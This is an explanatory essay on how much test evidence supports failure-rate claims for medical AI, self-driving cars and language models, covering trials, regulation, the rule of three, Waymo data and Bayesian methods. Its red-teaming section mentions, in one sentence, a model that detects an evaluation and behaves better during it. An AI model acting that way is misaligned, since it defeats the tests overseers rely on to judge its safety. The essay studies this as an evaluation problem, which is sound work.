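The investigators designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening would not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, a limit they set in advance. The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial succeeded. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. But the news site ecancer reported that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The 12% is only the point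 estimate, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

These rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, so even a trial of more than 100,000 women provides little evidence about small differences in missed cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found, was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The published figures imply that screening found around 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, so most of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing afterwards. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared only after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. But the gain was in invasive cancers,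 not the earliest kind, which makes it more likely to benefit patients.

In a safety case, the trial supports a claim about the combination of the software, the trial's rules for assigning one reader or two, and Swedish radiologists. A hospital that used the same software to replace both radiologists could not rely on the trial's results.

### What the FDA, the EU and Britain require

The FDA set out its expectations for such studies in January 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft of non-binding recommendations. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising the draft a top priority for fiscal year 2027. The draft's appendix on performance validation covers much of what the IDx-DR investigators did: fixing plans before the study, preventing experts and users from seeing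 each other's answers, and not adjusting the model in response to test results.

According to the appendix, a developer can show success by comparing a confidence limit with a performance goal set in advance. The FDA generally does not accept a main analysis based on the point estimate alone. The developer has to justify the goal clinically, for example from the literature.

Some of the other recommendations deal with less obvious ways to get a misleading number:

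- **Repeated measurements.** If the 180 detections in 200 came from both eyes of 100 patients, and the software always gave both eyes of a patient the same verdict, the study would contain only 100 independent results. The interval would then start at 82.6%, not 85.1%, and the software would miss its 85% goal. The FDA therefore asks developers to account for several results from one patient.
- **Discarded images.** The FDA imagines two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs as poor. That app may score better simply because it has avoided the hard cases. Developers should report how many images the software rejects and recalculate the results as if it had got all of them wrong.
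- **Subgroups.** Developers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, among others. They need enough patients for a statistically firm result only if they make a specific claim about a subgroup.

The last of these recommendations is a compromise. Requiring firm results in every subgroup would make many studies unaffordable, but without that requirement a developer can meet the recommendation with a subgroup result of 18 detections out of 20. The FDA does warn that telling users about a significant risk in some group of patients may not be enough to control it.

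In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Makers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. According to the National Law Review (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Makers of medical devices need clinical evidence under a separate EU regulation, both before and after that date.

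Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require a device to perform as its maker intends, with risks that are acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. The NHS clinical risk standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, add duties to identify and control hazards.

None of these regimes sets a general numerical threshold for accuracy. The 75% and 77.5% goals for IDx-DR applied only to that trial and followed discussion with the FDA. Setting goals case by case is reasonable because the right figure depends heavily on the disease, the population and the other safeguards, as the previous section's calculations show. But it also leaves the developer to propose the goal, and a developer has an obvious interest in a low one. A sensitivity goal of 75% allows the software to miss a quarter of the patients with disease. Abràmoff and colleagues point to earlier studies in which ophthalmologists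 who examined the eye directly detected only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard. That argument bases the goal on existing care, with the weaknesses such arguments have, rather than on a tolerable number of injuries.

### What makers publish

Hospitals often cannot check the evidence for a device. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public FDA summaries of 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 devices, the makers had reported only retrospective studies, which use data that already exist. The summaries of 59 devices omitted the sample size, and the median among the rest was 300. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

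Even the median study leaves a lot of uncertainty. If half of its 300 patients had the disease and the software detected 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 84% to 94%. In a subgroup with a fifth of those patients and the same detection rate, it would run from about 74% to 97%.

That audit is now old and the FDA has authorised many more AI devices since, but the evidence does not seem to have changed as much. Medical Device Network reports that many AI devices on the US market still rely mainly on retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks. Most devices also reach the market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The hospital cannot use a result in its own safety case if the public summary omits the confidence interval, although the maker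 may have calculated one and the FDA may have seen it.

The simplest improvement would be to publish counts such as "173 of 198", not just "87% sensitive". Readers need the counts to calculate a confidence interval and to see how it changes when unreadable images are treated as errors.

### Generative systems

An accuracy study assumes that each patient gets one output, which is either right or wrong. That assumption fails for generative AI, which produces text or images. A patient can type anything, the software can answer the same question differently on different days, and an answer may be partly right. An error may also appear only after ten turns of conversation.

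MedTech Dive quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that uses generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consulting firm Innolitics, counts one UpDoc product as a cleared language-model device. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes that product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

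In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might assess such devices. The agency stresses on its web page for the paper that the document is not guidance and does not set out what evidence it will expect. The paper starts from the premise that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted in Digital Health Insights). Medical schools cannot test a student on every possible patient either, so the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify.

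The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing the user to an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. In the FDA examples that Innolitics repeats, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk.

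Testing would have two parts. The first is benchmarking, in which the developer runs the finished product, not just the underlying language model, through large sets of test cases. The FDA proposes ten areas to test, including whether the software recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose, admits uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers to reworded questions. The second is clinical confirmation, which uses more realistic evidence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of such evidence, from tests on past patients' records, through "shadow deployment", where the software runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its output, to prospective clinical studies.

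A benchmark, such as the set of deliberately foggy stop signs, cannot yield a failure rate for a safety case because it does not have the mix of cases that patients will bring. Shadow deployment has the right mix, so it can yield that rate, and it puts no patient at risk. But it cannot show how patients and doctors would react to the model's answers, since they never see them.

A study also needs a way to decide which answers are wrong. The FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. The panel is a much stricter standard, because it would catch mistakes that a median clinician makes. Whoever marks the answers should be independent of the developer, and the FDA would apply the same condition to a language model that does the marking. The developer would also have to measure that model's error rate, because if it overlooks 10%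 of dangerous answers, the study will understate how often they occur.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Much of the criticism concerns missing detail. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA does not say how much testing each level of risk would require. Lenz, who advises device makers, objects that the agency skipped the earlier question of how a developer should derive the criteria for passing. Her objection is the more serious one, because unless someone has worked out how many dangerous answers are tolerable, there is nothing to compare a study's result to, however large the study.

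In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce dislikes the language of competence. It asks for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions, and for objective rules on how to place a device on the two scales. Some of its members would have to pay for the tests, but it is right to ask for specific tasks and conditions, because a claim that software is "clinically competent" includes no performance rate or setting. The Chamber also wants developers of triage systems to count both false positives, which send healthy people to hospital, and false negatives, which keep sick people at home.

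Doctors and hospitals are more concerned with who is responsible for errors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that their representatives want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, since those companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would increase that responsibility.

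### Prescription renewals in Utah

Some language models already make medical decisions. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, without a doctor deciding on each one.

The company's best-known figure comes from *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat et al., 2025), which compared the system with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of consultations, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. The treatment-plan figure is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from 98.0% to 99.7%.

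But the figure, though precise, does not measure how well the system handles repeat prescriptions. Someone with a sore throat needs a diagnosis and a plan, while someone who wants more blood pressure tablets needs the system to notice if their kidneys have worsened, if another doctor has prescribed a drug that interacts with the tablets, or if they have stopped taking them. The study did not measure how often the system notices such things. Agreement with a clinician also does not prove that the system is right, because both can overlook the same problem. Nor does the percentage show whether the four or so disagreements in 500 were trivial or dangerous.

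The pilot could produce better evidence, because its rules require doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and these are real requests from the people the system is meant to serve. If the doctors found no errors in 250, the true error rate in that class could still be as high as 1.2%. For others to judge whether that is acceptable, Utah would need to publish how many renewals the doctors would have refused, how much harm each mistake could have done, and whether the doctors had seen the system's decision before making their own.

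## How many tests a failure-rate claim needs

The 1.2% limit on the error rate in the Utah pilot comes from a short formula. A developer can also use the formula in reverse to find how many tests are needed to support a given failure-rate claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with an unknown probability *p*. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

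(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 tests with no failures, it gives 3/250, or 1.2%.

Solving for *n* instead gives the number of failure-free tests a claim requires. If one test fails, the formula must also include the chance of exactly one failure, and the equation becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

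| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence with one failure | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 4,603 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

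A test plan that allows no failures can reject software that is much better than claimed. If the claim is at most 1 failure in 1,000, software that fails 1 time in 10,000 is ten times better than it needs to be, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. If the developer plans 4,740 tests and allows one failure, the chance of rejecting this software drops to about 8%. The developer has to choose between these plans before testing begins. Someone who plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and continues to 4,740 gives the software a second chance to pass, which raises the pass rate for software that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 from 5% to about 7.6%.

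In the worked example, the retinal software was allowed to miss at most 1% of diseased patients, or 0.1% if the health service gave the human grader no credit. Only patients with the disease can be used to test this claim. Supporting the 1% limit takes 299 such patients with no misses, and supporting the 0.1% limit takes 2,995. Where 1% of people have the disease, clinics would have to photograph about 30,000 people to find 299 patients and 300,000 to find 2,995.

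Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of a test run with no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessors had reason to believe before the test.

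### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the 2,995 tests are independent. Similar tests, such as two photographs from the same patient, provide less evidence than their number suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction to tests of language models, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of tests in a group of similar ones and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Running 2,995 tests without a failure is then equivalent to about 1,580 independent tests, which support a failure-rate claim of about 1 in 530 instead of 1 in 1,000. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation within groups weakens the claim that the tests can support.

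It is sometimes unclear what counts as one test. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published report on its language model Claude 2, which gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but 4 in 328 is a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response.

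The test cases must also come from the operational profile, the mix of cases expected in use, because a test run without failures on one mix does not bound the failure rate on another.

The system must also stay unchanged during testing. Suppose the retinal software misses a patient on test 2,000, and the developer retrains it and runs another 995 tests without a miss. Only those 995 tests count towards a claim about the new version, because the earlier 2,000 were of different software. They support a claim of about 1 in 330. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has all ten faults fixed. Both programs end with no known faults, but Daniels and Tudor expect only the second to keep revealing new ones.

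Finally, someone has to recognise each failure. If the specialists who mark the tests overlook half of the software's misses, a run with no recorded failures that appears to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 supports only 1 in 500. If they always overlook one kind of disease, the run gives no information about misses of that kind. The experts in the IDx-DR trial, for instance, overlooked most cases of swelling at the centre of the retina.

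Mistakes in the opposite direction also cause problems, even when they are rare. If 1 in 1,000 of the specialists' diagnoses of disease is wrong, perfect software will appear to fail about three times in 2,995 tests. The developer could ask the specialists to recheck those three cases, but rechecking only apparent failures would remove false failures without finding any that were overlooked.

### Where testing runs out

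Aviation allows about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 340 years for a thousand machines.

Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about 1 in 10 billion per hour. The average wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a good estimate of the rate would require far more than one failure.

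Most of the paper is about possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate by removing each bug as it is found, measuring how much longer the program then runs before failing, and fitting a curve to the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

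Another shortcut is to have separate teams write two versions of the software and run them side by side. On a one-hour flight, each version would need a failure probability of only about 1 in 32,000, which would take around 95,000 tests without a failure to show. This works only if the two versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor describe, separately written programs were each extremely reliable, but more than one of them failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

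Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely but a laboratory can test it quickly, a short test can cover years of use. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their billion-to-one example takes 1.3 years to test. They did not expect this to help much, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check every answer. Retinal software fits the exception better than a flight computer does. It is used on each patient once a year, and a developer can run it on many thousands of stored photographs, but photographs with a trustworthy diagnosis are in short supply.

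Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* after examining a broader range of evidence. They showed that each kind of evidence developers offered, including testing, redundancy and good engineering practice, had limits as requirements became stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these still fell short of the requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. They concluded that society could deploy systems with such requirements with limited confidence, refuse to deploy them, or openly accept a less strict requirement. They objected to demanding a very low failure rate and then certifying the system by a method that could not demonstrate it.

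Later writers often cited the paper as setting a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini denied having proposed one. The limit depends on the system, on the evidence that developers can collect, and on how much testing they can do. Faster computers had already moved the limit by making very long simulated tests feasible. But after a billion simulated tests, possible errors in the simulator and in the program that marks the answers are a bigger source of doubt than chance.

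Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand. Littlewood and Strigini report that the figure for a newer reactor design was 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, this raises the number of failure-free demands needed from 30 million to 3 billion.

### Engineers who reject the numbers

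Some practising engineers think it is a mistake to give design faults a probability at all. Hardware that worked yesterday may fail today because metal fatigues and circuits burn out. Software does not wear out, and given exactly the same input and internal state, it will either always fail or never fail.

Daniels and Tudor object to the formula's assumption that every test has the same chance of failure. They imagine a program with a counter that works up to 65,535 and then returns to zero, producing a wrong answer. A tester who ran the program 65,535 times would see no failures and, by the rule of three, would put the failure rate below 1 in 21,800, but the next run would certainly fail. A program that mishandles 29 February could likewise run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 without an error and then fail the next day.

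Instead of failure rates, they recommend better requirements, mathematical proof that the program meets them, and testing as a supplement. DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, also does not assign failure rates to software. They defend the standard by pointing out that in nearly 30 years, nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under it or its predecessor but failed to meet the software's own requirements. In accidents where software did contribute, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

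Littlewood and Strigini had already answered the general objection to using probabilities in 2011. The program may be deterministic, but nobody knows when it will meet an input that makes it fail, and probability is the natural way to describe that uncertainty. The engineers who reject probabilities also disagree about which practices are best, and they can't settle this without asking which practices lead to fewer accidents. Littlewood and Strigini count it as a benefit of the method if the calculation shows little ground for confidence in a system before it enters service.

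Assessors should take the objection seriously for systems with memory, such as a chatbot whose tenth answer depends on the previous nine, but it is much weaker for software that classifies each photograph separately. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between uses. Their remedy is hardest to apply to machine learning, because it depends on proving that software meets a written requirement, and no one can write that requirement for these systems. The airliner record they rely on is also statistical evidence of the kind they distrust, since it counts failures over a large amount of use.

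### Self-driving cars

Road vehicles provide the best test of these limits because the human failure rate is well known and companies have driven so many miles. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive to show that it was safe. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

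That calculation assumes a perfect record. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive roughly 6 billion miles, with more than 50 deaths along the way, before the upper bound on their rate fell below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the distance needed ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

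Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
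|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |
| Crash with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Crash that injured a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Crash that injured a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Head-on crash with an airbag deployment | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |
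| Secondary crash with an airbag deployment | 30 | 19 | Not statistically significant |

The difference in serious crashes is too large to be explained by chance. At 95% confidence, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of up to about 7.8, which is less than a seventh of the human figure. The mileage is also enough to show a difference between Waymo and human drivers in injuries and airbag deployments, but not in some of the rarer types of crash.

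Waymo does not report a comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would only come close to the 95% standard. Results for individual cities can have the same problem. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A driver no safer than them would have a 15% chance of having none.

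The comparison has other limits. Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software, so the record doesn't measure the safety of any single version, and a somewhat worse new version could take a long time to affect the average. The figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a lower crash rate does not show that Waymo is better than a sober, attentive driver. But human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does. Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for any reported injury, so the other figures probably understate its advantage.

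An outside check agrees fairly well. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers had to judge which reported crashes a person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

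The record does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because Waymo drove nearly all of these miles after it had decided that its cars were safe enough to go without a driver. The miles could not have been the basis for that decision. They confirm it in hindsight, starting with the most frequent outcomes. A hospital should likewise expect to learn within months whether new software causes too many needless referrals, but perhaps only after years whether it causes more blindness.

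### How far one clean result should move a belief

An upper bound shows which failure rates are implausible given the test results. A regulator may instead want to know how much a test that finds no failures should change the odds that a system is unsafe. Kaur works this out for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a language model into harmful output.

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to either 1 prompt in 1,000, which would be unacceptable, or 1 in 2,000, which would be acceptable. Testers try 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and see no harmful output. The chance of this result is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%, for the unacceptable model and 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77%, for the acceptable one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A regulator multiplies the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by this ratio, so one who began at even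 odds would lower that probability only from 50% to about 44%.

The same result gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Both rates are far below that, so the bound does not help to choose between them.

The same test distinguishes failure rates better when harms are more frequent. For 1 in 100 against 1 in 200, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which lowers a 50% probability of the worse rate to 7%. Even one harmful output in 520 would count in the model's favour, because about five would be expected at the worse rate. For 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000, one harmful output has a ratio of 1.54 and raises a 50% probability of the worse rate to about 61%, a larger change than a clean run would produce at those rates.

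Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. How much of a shift a regulator needs depends on how bad each possible error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than a needless delay, a regulator who starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. That takes 9,204 prompts without a failure when the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. If the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

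The ratio depends on how differently the two kinds of model behave under the test, so a better-chosen test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Suppose retinal screening software misses either 10% or 5% of diseased patients, and 1% of patients have the disease. Among all patients, those miss rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same as in Kaur's example. A clean run on 520 randomly chosen patients therefore has a ratio of 0.77. But only about five of the 520 have the disease, and the rest could not have revealed a miss. A developer would learn about as much by testing five diseased patients, and testing 43 without a miss would reduce the odds that the software has the higher miss rate by a factor of ten.

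For language models, Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Matching that evidence with ordinary prompts, at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, would take about 4,400 prompts in a row without harm. With a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures would provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the first kind of campaign. To be informative, a test must therefore succeed often against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones.

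These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testers can estimate the first by running the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability, but few laboratories publish the result. Estimating the second requires a model known to be acceptable, which is harder to find. A campaign also counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because an expert chooses each prompt based on the last answer. If the model detects the campaign and behaves better during it, the campaign's failure to elicit the dangerous ability is weaker evidence of safety than calculated.

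## Combining test results with prior evidence

Kaur's regulator started from even odds and did not have to defend them. A real assessor usually knows something before the first test, such as how carefully the developer worked, how similar systems turned out, and which errors a simpler backup would catch. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate, and updates it with the test results. This can greatly reduce the testing needed, but whoever chooses the prior also influences the result.

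### Updating a Beta prior

The Beta distribution is the usual prior for a failure rate because it is easy to update. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works roughly as if the assessor had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. After *k* failures in *n* tests, it becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and the estimated chance of failure on the next use is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

An assessor with no opinion might choose Beta(1, 1), which makes every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Suppose the retinal software then examines 299 diseased patients and misses none of them. The distribution becomes Beta(1, 300). The estimated chance of missing the next diseased patient is 1 in 301, and the miss rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.99%. The classical limit for these patients was almost identical, at 1%, but only the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the miss rate is below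 the limit.

Another standard prior for an assessor with no opinion is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours rates near 0 and 100%. With this prior, the same 299 patients give a limit of about 0.64%. A developer who argued for Beta(1, 999) could claim a miss rate below 0.3% before testing any patients. The three priors would lead to similar answers if the software had missed dozens of patients in a much larger test, but with no misses, the choice of prior can decide whether the software passes.

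Zhao and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) that, for safety-critical systems in general, any particular shape of prior is questionable when there is little or no failure data. They add that people rarely hold beliefs as detailed as a full distribution. An assessor may have good reasons for being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a Beta prior also implies a precise probability for every other range of rates, and no one has given reasons for those probabilities.

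### One belief and the worst case

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only beliefs they can justify, often a single statement such as the 80% above. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer to the question at hand.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea after the licensing of Sizewell B, a nuclear station with two protection systems, one based on software and a simpler one based on hardware. The software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted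 that. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and will say nothing more. In the least favourable prior, the 99% sits at exactly 1 in 10,000, and the remaining 1% belongs to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next use is then

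0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101,

or about 1 in 99. In general, if the doubt is *x* and the claimed rate is *y*, the chance is *x* + *y* − *xy*. The doubt is usually much larger than the claimed rate, so it dominates the result. To treat 1 in 1,000 as certain, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000.

Fifty tests without a failure reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the next use from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 5,800. Before testing, the remaining 1% of probability had to allow for a system that always fails, but the first test would have exposed such a system. After 50 successful tests, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about 2% of the time, because it could plausibly pass them all and still fail soon afterwards.

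But no number of tests can bring the estimated failure rate below 1 in 10,000, because the assessor never stated any belief in a lower rate. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the assessor could also state a probability that the system has no faults. Even if this probability starts small, it approaches 1 as failure-free tests accumulate. It is reasonable to believe that a simple shutdown system might have no faults when its designers have proved parts of it correct. The same belief would be unreasonable for the retinal software, because everyone expects it to miss some patients.

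The least favourable prior also depends on the question. If the assessor wants the chance of failure on the next use, the least favourable prior after 50 tests places the doubt at a failure rate of about 2%. If the assessor wants the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, it places the doubt just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from a good one by testing. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst case for one question to answer another gives a result that is too optimistic.

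### Miles saved and miles added

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND question of how far self-driving cars must go without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their assessor has some prior confidence *θ* that the cars meet the developer's own goal, a death rate *ε* that is a hundredth of the human rate *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the least favourable probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is

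*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / (*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ).

The middle column below gives their figures for the miles needed to reach 95%. The last column applies the same formula to the retinal software, for an assessor who wants to show a miss rate below 1% and has some prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%.

| Starting point | Miles without a death | Diseased patients without a miss |
|---|---|---|
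| Classical calculation | 275 million | 299 |
| 90% confident that the stricter goal is met | 69 million | 83 |
| 10% confident that the stricter goal is met | 476 million | 569 |

A strong prior belief reduces the required driving by three-quarters, while a weak one increases it by almost as many miles. A prior confidence of about 50% neither reduces nor increases the driving required for the cars. At 95%, the formula requires no driving because the assessor already has the required confidence. The method removes hidden assumptions from the prior, but it doesn't show whether the assessor was justified in having 90% prior confidence.

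Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. In an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues admit that how to support strong enough prior beliefs "remains an unsolved problem".

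After one death on the road, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles to show a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. The conservative method requires more because the least favourable prior now puts the assessor's 90% probability on the safest car that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, with one death per million billion miles. Such a car would almost never have had the accident, so the accident counts heavily against the assessor's belief. The requirement therefore depends on a rate that nobody can measure. If the safest possible car had one death per thousand billion miles instead, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

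An assessor can also use the method to apply existing evidence to a new version of the software or to a new city. For example, the old version may have driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor may have some confidence that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
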